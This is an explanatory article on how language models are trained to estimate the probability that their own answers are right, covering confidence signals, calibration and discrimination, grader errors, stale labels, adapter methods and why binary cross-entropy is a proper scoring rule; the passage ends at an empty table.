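# Training language models to predict their own errors with binary cross-entropy, and how the resulting confidence fails

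## What it means for a language model to state its confidence

Confidence estimation for language models means giving each answer a probability of being right. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader usually can't tell from the prose which are right. A probability beside each answer would help if it were accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% were right. One common way to get these probabilities is to grade a batch of the model's own answers and train a predictor on the grades. Other methods need no training, and some need only the text the model writes.

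### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A program then samples one token (draws it at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Suppose the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?", and the model gives the first token "Thomas" (as in Thomas Jefferson, the right answer) a probability of 0.8 and "James" (as in James Monroe) 0.2. About one run in five will start with "James" and will probably give a wrong answer, even though the model is the same each time.

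Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draws vary. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the 0.8 and 0.2 as they are, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks the top token almost every time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that models typically do better with some randomness than with none. But randomness also means that the same question can get both right and wrong answers, so any single answer is a noisy sign of what the model can do.

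A model first learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it further, mostly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Position*. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make it more likely to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Either method can train confidence as well as answers.

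### Five sources of a confidence number

The most direct source of a confidence number is the probability of the answer's own tokens. Multiplying the 0.8 for "Thomas" by the probability of "Jefferson" after "Thomas", say 0.95, gives 0.76 for the whole answer. But this is the probability of one wording, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A real model also puts some probability on "Jefferson", "President Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson", so each wording can get a low probability even if the model hardly ever names anyone else. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the right answer got 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated". Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem because the answer is a single letter.

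P(True) also avoids this problem for open questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model the question again with a proposed answer, such as "Thomas Jefferson", and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option (A), so there is only one token to look at, however many ways there are to name Jefferson. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50%, whatever the answer. It did better on short questions when the prompt first listed several of the model's own sampled answers. In the paper's example, about the third president, these are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington.

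P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the predicted chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has given any answer. Kadavath and colleagues obtained it by adding a small output layer to the model and training it on questions that the model had already attempted. The layer takes as input the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each token.

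P(IK) and P(True) estimate different things. If the five sampled presidents were typical, the model would answer correctly two times in five, so the ideal P(IK) would be 0.4. The ideal P(True) would be 1 for Jefferson and 0 for Monroe, because a finished answer is already right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that the choice of event doesn't determine the method. Before models gave any answer, they asked them whether they could answer the question and took the probability of "Yes". *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports confidence collected both before and after the model solved a problem, each time in words and from hidden states.

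Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's reply. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's answer, and the request "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?", to be answered on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reply is 85, the confidence is 0.85. Stated confidence is the only one of the five that an ordinary user can get by asking. But the 85 is sampled text, and it doesn't have to match the probability of "Thomas Jefferson" or any other internal quantity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that stated numbers may be right on average over many questions without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular one.

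The last source is agreement among repeated samples. If the model is asked a question ten times and seven answers name the same person, the confidence is 0.7. In the list of five presidents, Jefferson appears twice, more than anyone else, so the confidence is 0.4. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same, so that "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" are counted together. This method measures how consistent the answers are, whether or not they are right, so a model that answered "James Monroe" all ten times would get a confidence of 1.0 for a false answer.

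| Signal | For the third-president question | Access | Added cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's token probability | Probability of the string "Thomas Jefferson" | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" for the proposed answer "Thomas Jefferson" | Token probabilities | One short query |
| P(IK), from a trained layer | Predicted success rate before any answer | Hidden states | Less than one token |
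| Stated confidence | "85" in the reply | Text only | A short piece of text |
| Agreement | Share of samples that name Jefferson | Text only | Several full answers |

Users' access to a model often determines which confidence method they choose, before anyone compares the methods' quality. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods for medical consultation, of which only 11 work from text alone. The other 16 need token probabilities or hidden states, which the researchers treat as available only for openly released models. Some commercial services expose a limited number of token probabilities, but according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), users can often use only stated confidence and sampling.

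Users of the newest models have even fewer methods to choose from. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before replying, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. The same rule applies to temperature settings. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature settings too, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Users of these models can still sample repeatedly, but only at the temperature the provider has chosen. They can also estimate P(True) without token probabilities by asking for a true-or-false verdict several times and calculating the share of "true" replies, as the medical comparison does. Predictors that use hidden states have no such workaround, so they are available only to the company that runs the model and to anyone using a model with public weights.

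### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence number can be good in two separate ways, as weather forecasts show. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often it rains. But they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because they are the same on rainy days as on dry ones.

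A second forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain before every rainy day and an 80% chance before every dry one. These forecasts are badly calibrated, since it never rains on the 80% days. But they have perfect discrimination, because anyone who noticed the pattern could tell from the forecast whether it would rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates one outcome from the other, whatever the numbers are.

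A language model's confidence can also be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse can also happen. If a model gets 60% of trivia questions right and attaches 60% to every answer, it is calibrated on those questions, but the number doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 97%, a person can sort them but should not read either number as the chance that the answer is right. The second fault is easier to fix, because someone with graded answers can relabel the numbers, whereas relabelling a constant still leaves every answer with the same number. Calibration always holds for a particular set of cases, so the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day would be badly calibrated after moving to a desert.

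### The training recipe and its uses

In the standard method, the model answers questions whose correct answers are known, and a person or a program marks each answer right or wrong. Developers then fit a confidence predictor to these grades. The predictor may be a small layer on the hidden states, or the language model itself with adapted weights. The fitting minimises binary cross-entropy, a loss that is close to zero when the predictor gave a high probability to the correct grade and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Giving a wrong answer a very high probability of being right therefore adds far more to the loss than giving it a moderate one. On a new question, the predictor's output is used as the model's confidence in its answer.

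Training a predictor can be worth the trouble because the quality of untrained signals varies a great deal between models. Yang and colleagues estimated each model's chance of answering a question correctly from 100 samples, then measured the average squared gap between that chance and various confidence numbers, so lower scores are better. On trivia questions, a predictor trained on the hidden states of the open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.12. Stated confidence scored 0.25 and the probability of "Yes" scored 0.33, while numbers picked at random would score 0.29. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence came close to the trained predictor on trivia (0.12 against 0.10) and beat it on all three mathematics sets. Training a predictor is therefore not always worth it, and finding out whether it is for a given model requires graded answers.

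A system can use a model's confidence to decide when to defer (pass a doubtful question to a human expert), when to abstain (leave the question unanswered because confidence is below a threshold), and when to give the answer with a warning. It needs only discrimination to hold back the least certain tenth of its answers, but it also needs calibration to tell a user that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, or to weigh an expert's fee against the cost of a mistake.

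Warnings matter because readers respond strongly to them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 64% of the time when it opened with the milder "I believe it's", and 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Readers are therefore likely to accept a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence.

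### Early work

In 2020 Jiang and colleagues tested three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, on a wide range of question-answering datasets. They compared the probabilities of the candidate answers with how often the models were right, and found the models badly calibrated, with confidence often close to 0 or 1. Asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, T5 put nearly all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis. Fine-tuning for calibration raised the probability of photosynthesis to 0.83. The study's remedies still worked on the answers' probabilities.

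Two years later Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer. They argued that token probabilities express uncertainty about wording, while users need uncertainty about the claim. Their training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, a rough substitute for grading each answer because an easy problem in a hard category got a low label.

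They also trained a version of P(True) with binary cross-entropy on whether each answer was right, an early example of the standard method. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the model's stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.22, against 0.34 for the trained P(True). On multiplication and division, P(True) had the lower error, at 0.12 against 0.16.

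Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(IK) the same year, with models of up to 52 billion weights. They first tried two versions. In one, the model was asked how confidently it could answer a question and wrote a percentage. In the other, an added layer produced the number. They hoped the written version would adapt better to new kinds of question when the prompt included a few examples. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they continued with the added layer, but noted that the written version deserved another try. The layer's estimates were very well calibrated on trivia similar to its training data, but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion.

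## Collecting graded answers and building the confidence predictor

Before grading any answers, developers have to decide whether the predictor should estimate the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, as in P(IK), or the probability that one finished answer is correct, as in P(True). P(IK) takes less compute and is available before the model answers, so a system can use it to send a hard question to a stronger model without generating a first attempt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that a predictor that reads both question and answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as one that reads only the question.

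The answer contains useful information, though. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained predictors for multiple-choice questions on the question alone, the question plus the chosen letter, and the question plus the model's full written reply. Adding the letter improved the predictions, and using the full reply improved them further. A predictor given the answer is therefore better for deciding whether to show it, while P(IK) is suited to deciding whether to attempt an answer.

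The event also depends on how the program picks tokens. Suppose a model at temperature 1 names Jefferson as the third president 40% of the time, Monroe 35% and Adams 25%. The ideal P(IK) is 0.4. But many applications use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With greedy decoding, this model would start with "Thomas" every time and always be right. If the shares of Jefferson and Monroe were swapped, it would always be wrong, although the ideal P(IK) at temperature 1 would fall only to 0.35.

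A predictor trained on sampled answers can be accurate about samples but badly wrong about greedy answers. The safest approach is to collect the training answers with the same settings that users will get. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, whereas *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) graded one greedy answer per question.

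### Thirty answers to each question

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) mainly on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. Each prompt contained ten other trivia questions with their answers, followed by the question to be answered. The examples were meant to make the model reply in the expected short format, because a program graded the replies by comparing strings. The model answered each question 30 times.

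Suppose 20 of the 30 answers were right. The researchers then added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The question is the same in every copy, so the predictor gives them all the same probability q of "I know", and their average loss is −[⅔ ln q + ⅓ ln(1−q)]. One copy with a label of ⅔ would give the same loss, which is smallest when q is ⅔. The researchers used copies only for convenience.

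Even 30 answers give only an estimate of the model's success rate. If the true rate is ⅔, the share of right answers in a sample of 30 typically differs from it by about 9 percentage points. The label on a single copy is much noisier because it is either 0 or 1. The researchers found that such noisy labels required an unusually large batch, which is the number of examples the training program averages over before each adjustment of the weights. They used 7,680, which is as many copies as 256 questions produce at 30 each.

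The predictor was the added output layer, called a value head, which turns the hidden state at a token into a single number, z. The logistic function, 1/(1+e^−z), converts z into a probability. The head produces a number at every token, but the loss used only the one at the last token of the question, when the model had read all of it. The researchers trained the whole network along with the head, at a third of the learning rate used in the original training. The head can give a probability at any point in a text, unlike the written version they dropped, in which the model chose among 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

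### How grades mislead

A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 (one with divisors other than 1 and itself). There are 74 such numbers, so a model that picked at random would be right about 22 times in 30, and the question's label would be close to 0.75. The label is still an accurate forecast of how often the model will be right, and it misleads only people who take P(IK) as a measure of knowledge. Multiple-choice questions cause a milder form of the same problem, since guessing among four options gives a success rate of 25%.

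Grading mistakes do more harm because they also make the label wrong as a forecast. String comparison can mark "NYC" wrong when the reference answer is "New York City". A looser program that accepts any reply containing the reference answer still makes this mistake, and it also accepts a rambling reply that lists several answers if one of them is correct.

Suppose a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right. Among answers with a true 95% chance of being right, it will mark 85.6% as right (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.856). A predictor that fits these grades perfectly will give such answers 85.6% confidence. In general, a true chance of p becomes 0.02 + 0.88p, so even an answer that is certain to be right gets 90%. A developer who tests the predictor with the same grader won't notice the error, because the test grades contain the same mistakes. On that test, a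 predictor that gave the true 95% would look overconfident by 9.4 points.

If the grader's error rates were the same for all answers, the predictor would still rank the answers correctly, and anyone who knew the two rates could recover the true chance that an answer is correct, here (0.856 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.95. But real graders do better on some subjects than on others. Kapoor and colleagues compared three automatic graders with people on questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. They removed the answer options, so the model had to write its own answers. A grading model then received the question, the reference answer and the written answer, and output yes or no for whether the two answers were equivalent. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy measured by each grader and the accuracy measured by people.

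| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade their own training data because it was fast and cheap, although it did slightly worse than substring matching on anatomy and mathematics. A predictor trained on its grades could learn a difference between anatomy and philosophy that comes partly from the grader. The table probably understates the problem because it compares overall accuracy, so a grader that wrongly rejected ten answers and wrongly accepted ten others would show no difference.

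Mistakes of this kind matter more as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, the grader from the example above, which rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, will mark 14.4% of the model's answers wrong. About two thirds of those answers will be right, so most of the "errors" the predictor learns from will be the grader's mistakes.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 100 TriviaQA questions, and a program compared the replies with lists of accepted answers. The researchers then checked by hand every reply the program had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 and three of Sonnet's 12 were right. In one case, the reference answer for the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors was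 ten, but the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers also dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed.

These corrections raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919, and made the models' confidence look substantially better calibrated. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a confident right answer that is mistakenly marked wrong looks like overconfidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 99 questions were left per model. Meyer and colleagues also checked only the replies marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the program had accepted stayed in the data.

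Longer texts are harder to grade. In the same work, Sonnet 5 compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles and labelled 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 labels by hand and overturned 15.

### How labels go out of date

Even perfect grades apply only to one version of the model, with one prompt and one sampling setting. After an update, the model will correctly answer some questions it used to get wrong and miss a few it used to get right. The old labels for those questions are then wrong, and so is whatever the predictor learned from them.

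Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied this with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They used three open models with several released checkpoints each. For two of the models, they trained confidence predictors on checkpoints from the first 30% of training and applied the predictors to checkpoints from 40% onwards.

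Testing on all questions is a poor way to detect stale labels, because most grades don't change between checkpoints. Models tend to learn common facts early and keep them, and they never learn many obscure ones. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly. A predictor that had only learned which questions are hard would give both checkpoints the same confidence, which can't be right for both. On these questions, predictors trained on early checkpoints consistently did worse than predictors trained on the later checkpoints themselves, even where the two scored about equally well on the full set. Training one predictor on several checkpoints at once reduced the problem.

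Agreement among a model's own answers needs no labels, but on the questions whose grades had changed, it too did worse than a predictor trained on the later checkpoints. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, and the trained predictor had 0.890. On the questions whose grades had changed, the figures were 0.760 and 0.825. A developer who updates a model should therefore collect fresh grades, or at least test the old predictor on questions where the old and new versions differ.

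### Probes, adapters and prompts

Kadavath and colleagues trained a whole network, which takes a lot of compute. Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways to turn graded answers into a predictor with less compute, testing them on LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each.

The predictor that takes the least compute to train is a probe. The language model reads the question and the proposed answer, and a small separate network takes the hidden state from the last layer and outputs a probability. The language model stays frozen during training, so the probe can use only information that the last layer already contains, in whatever form the model stores it.

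Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the language model itself, but only slightly. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For each matrix W it modifies, LoRA freezes W and adds BA, the product of two thin trainable matrices, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, the setting that Kapoor and colleagues used, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, for a total of 65,536 trainable weights, or about 0.4% as many as W. Removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly, so the same network can write answers without them and judge those answers with them.

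In their LoRA design, Kapoor and colleagues kept the small network on top and trained it together with the adapters, so that the hidden states could change to suit the task. Their LoRA + Prompt design, a trained version of P(True), replaced the small network with a prompt that asked whether the answer was correct and offered the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes. They trained the adapters so that the probabilities of these two tokens fitted the grades.

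The training data came from 16 datasets, including science exams, reading comprehension and mathematics. The researchers used about 20,000 graded answers for training and held out 2,000 to adjust the probabilities at the end. They tested the predictors on MMLU. On multiple-choice questions, even the probe did better than methods without training. When the model had to write its own answers, good results required changing the model's features, and LoRA + Prompt did best. A frozen last layer apparently doesn't contain, in usable form, all the information about an answer that the network could compute if it were trained to judge it.

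But adapters can also do damage, because they give the training process more freedom to change the model. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a regularisation term, a penalty for moving the model's language predictions away from those of the original. The full objective was

binary cross-entropy + κ × JSD(p₀, p),

where p₀ is the original model's distribution over tokens, p is the adapted model's distribution, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each of the two distributions is from their average. (Their results table labels the penalty "KL", after the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they explain in an appendix that neither direction of that divergence worked well enough.)

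The penalty reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. AUROC hardly changed, going from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the predictor ranked the answers about equally well with or without the penalty, which mostly corrected the confidence values.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested smaller training sets, down to 200 examples. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the methods that used no training and were almost as useful as 20,000. More data continued to help, but the gains slowed after about 5,000. If careful grading takes two minutes per answer, one person can grade 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. A small set graded by an expert may well be more useful than a large one graded by a cheap model.

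Another way to reduce grading is to start with labels that don't require correct answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, first trained models to predict how much their own repeated answers would agree. A model trained this way can estimate agreement without repeated sampling, but it also learns to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently. They then trained on 1,000 graded answers to bring the predictions closer to correctness. This worked nearly as well as using the full set of about 560,000 graded answers.

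Xiao and colleagues later used much the same recipe. They trained with LoRA at rank 32 on about 10,000 replies graded by a judge model, making a single pass through the data with cross-entropy on the token "yes" or "no". For replies by Llama-3.1-8B to MMLU questions, their predictor had an ECE of 0.017, against 0.219 for P(True) without training, and an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.807. They built the predictor on a different model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the question of whether a predictor relies on self-knowledge at all. They also chose their batch size for good calibration, but settled on 16, far from the 7,680 of Kadavath and colleagues, so there is no single batch size to copy.

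### Training the model to write its confidence

Probes and adapters of this kind produce a number that a program has to read from inside the model. A model can also learn to write its confidence in the reply, but its training examples then need a target probability. A grade only records whether an answer was right or wrong, and the true probability is unknown. Lin, Hilton and Evans instead used the model's accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem as the target.

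In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) computed a target confidence for each individual answer. They sampled 100 answers to every question and merged those that differed only in punctuation or capitalization. If 40 of the 100 answers were "Thomas Jefferson", that answer had a frequency of 0.4. They then used the known correct answers to estimate how often answers with a given frequency were right, using isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down as frequency rises. If answers with a frequency of 0.4 were right 55% of the time, the corrected confidence was 0.55.

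Five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", each covered an equal part of the scale from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.55 falls in the middle part, so the training example would be "Thomas Jefferson" followed by "medium confidence". Supervised fine-tuning on such examples taught the model to write an answer and a phrase together, with no sampling needed afterwards.

On SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, Llama-3.2-3B trained in this way had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.545 when the original model was simply asked for its confidence. Much of the gain came from the isotonic regression, since the trained model reached only 0.680 without it. This is a little surprising, because a curve that never goes down can't reverse the order of two answers. It probably helped by changing which answers shared a phrase. Isotonic regression made almost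 no difference with two smaller models that were already well calibrated.

Hager and colleagues also had to decide how many wrong answers to include in the training set. Training only on right answers gives the model few examples of low confidence, but each wrong answer also teaches the model to give that answer. With Instruct-T5, a small model, going from no wrong answers to three per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 0.529 to 0.447. The same change had little effect on the accuracy of FLAN-T5, another small model. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on the questions used for calibration, and there the method no longer beat the model's own token probabilities (0.873 against 0.892). Confidence labels are therefore best collected on questions that did not appear with their answers in the model's training data, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on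 much of the web.

The larger models needed 2 million sampled answers per dataset, 100 for each of 20,000 questions. For SocialIQA, sampling took 350 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, and fine-tuning then took three hours on two of them. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, so a frontier model would need much more computing.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, removed the need for repeated sampling and for target numbers. Their model answers each question once and then writes a confidence between 0 and 100. At that point the training program looks up the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible number i, rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one, and computes the loss

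Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to writing "90" and 0.3 to writing "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. If the answer is right, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082. This is a form of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so ConfTuner departs from the standard recipe by not using cross-entropy on the grades.

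The choice of loss affects the confidence the model writes. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right two thirds of the time. If the training examples had "100" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones, a model that learned to imitate them would write "100" two thirds of the time and "0" the rest. Li and colleagues prove that their loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right, which here is 67.

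Training used 2,000 graded answers to questions from HotpotQA, which typically require several steps of reasoning, and took about four minutes on four GPUs. On other HotpotQA questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B. Although calibrated confidence minimizes the loss, training isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, so its confidence still differed from its accuracy by 42 percentage points on average.

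Li and colleagues also compared ConfTuner with a single trained layer on top of the frozen Llama model. Averaged over five datasets, AUROC was 0.674 for ConfTuner, 0.634 for a layer that started from random weights and 0.656 for one that started from the model's own output weights. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding about frozen features, though the gap is smaller when the layer starts from the output weights. Asking for the confidence before the answer lowered ConfTuner's average AUROC from 0.674 to 0.643 and raised its ECE from 0.108 to 0.177. The training prompt had put the answer first, so some of this difference may come from the unfamiliar order.

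Training a model to write its confidence also changes how it answers questions. After ConfTuner training, Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, while Ministral's accuracy rose on some other sets. The training grades came from the original model's answers, so they were slightly out of date by the time training ended. Regularisation does not reliably prevent these changes or preserve calibration. Li and colleagues added a term that kept Llama close to its original behaviour, because without it the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself, but the same term raised Ministral's ECE from 0.103 to 0.180. A separate adapter avoids the problem, because a program can switch it off while the model is answering.

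## Training with binary cross-entropy and why it should give honest probabilities

In the P(IK) example, the loss for a question with 20 right answers out of 30 was lowest at a confidence of ⅔, although every label was 0 or 1. For any success rate, the loss is lowest when the confidence equals that rate, which is why binary cross-entropy should give honest probabilities.

### Why the true probability gives the lowest loss

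Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the predictor outputs a confidence of q. The loss is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1−q) if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −[p ln q + (1−p) ln(1−q)].

Its derivative with respect to q is

(q − p) / [q(1 − q)].

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at q = p. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is also proper. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest at q = p. Absolute error, |q − y|, is not proper. If p is 0.67, its expected value is lowest at q = 1, so a predictor trained on it would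 give a probability of 1 to every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

The training program doesn't adjust q directly. It adjusts the weights that produce z, the number that the logistic function turns into q, as in the P(IK) head. This number is called the logit, and the logistic function is also called the sigmoid. In terms of q, the logit is z = ln(q/(1−q)), the logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 50% is a logit of 0, 90% is about 2.2, and 99% is about 4.6. Written in terms of z, the loss is ln(1+e^z) − yz, and its derivative is simply

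q − y.

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gives a gradient of −0.1, which raises the logit, and a wrong answer gives 0.9, which lowers it nine times as much. If nine answers in ten are right, the two effects cancel and the confidence stays at 0.9. If only eight in ten are right, the downward steps outweigh the upward ones and the confidence falls.

P(True) can be a probability even though a finished answer is already right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled fact. In practice, p is the share of right answers among all the cases that the predictor can't tell apart. Two predictors can therefore give different honest probabilities for the same answer. One that recognises only the topic of a question might give 70% to every geography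 answer, while one that also recognises obscure place names might give 90% to some of those answers and 40% to the rest.

### The cost of near-certainty

The table shows the losses for answers that are right two thirds of the time.

| Confidence | Cross-entropy if right | Cross-entropy if wrong | Expected cross-entropy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0.637 | 0.222 |
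| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.838 | 0.277 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.542 | 0.327 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both lowest at a predicted probability of 0.667, but cross-entropy rises much faster as the prediction approaches certainty. Raising the prediction from 0.667 to 0.99 multiplies cross-entropy by 2.4 and the Brier score by only 1.5. For a single answer, the Brier score can never exceed 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

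The gradients differ even more. For the Brier score, the gradient on the logit is 2(q − y)q(1 − q), which shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A wrong answer with 99% confidence gives a gradient of 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.02 under the Brier score. Cross-entropy is therefore much better at correcting confident errors during training, but it reacts just as strongly when a correct answer is mistakenly graded as wrong.

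For example, suppose a grader marks 20 of 1,000 correct answers as incorrect, and a predictor gives all 1,000 a confidence of 99.9%. The 980 correctly graded answers add about 1 to the total cross-entropy, and the 20 mislabelled ones add 138. Lowering the confidence to 98% for all 1,000 reduces the total cross-entropy by 30%, from 139 to 98, but reduces the total Brier score by less than 2%. Both losses are lowest at 98%, the share of answers marked correct, so switching to the Brier score wouldn't remove the bias. But under cross-entropy, a few bad grades can dominate the training signal. Because the predictor uses the same weights for every answer, training on those grades can also lower its confidence in correctly graded answers that resemble the mislabelled ones.

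If a grader instead accepts a wrong answer, the training step raises the predictor's confidence in similar wrong answers. When the predictor gave that answer a 1% chance of being right, the loss is 4.6. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics. The reference answers can also be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that some TriviaQA entries include wrong names among the accepted answers.

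Despite these differences, the choice between the two losses may matter little on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with each loss, to judge another model's answers to HotpotQA questions. The cross-entropy version had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, and the Brier version had 0.09 and 0.65. On other datasets, cross-entropy had a larger advantage in ECE, but both versions did much worse.

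### Two parts of the loss

A low loss requires more than calibration. Group all the answers that receive the same confidence q, and let c be the share of them that are right. The average loss is then the sum of two averages over the groups:

calibration part: c ln(c/q) + (1−c) ln[(1−c)/(1−q)]

refinement part: −[c ln c + (1−c) ln(1−c)]

The calibration part is zero only when q equals c in every group. The refinement part measures how mixed the groups are, so it is zero if each group contains only right or only wrong answers. It doesn't depend on the confidence numbers themselves. The Brier score splits the same way, into (q − c)² and c(1 − c).

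Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the easier half of a question set and 30% of the harder half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Three predictors would then have the following losses.

| Confidence on easier and harder half | Calibration part | Refinement part | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
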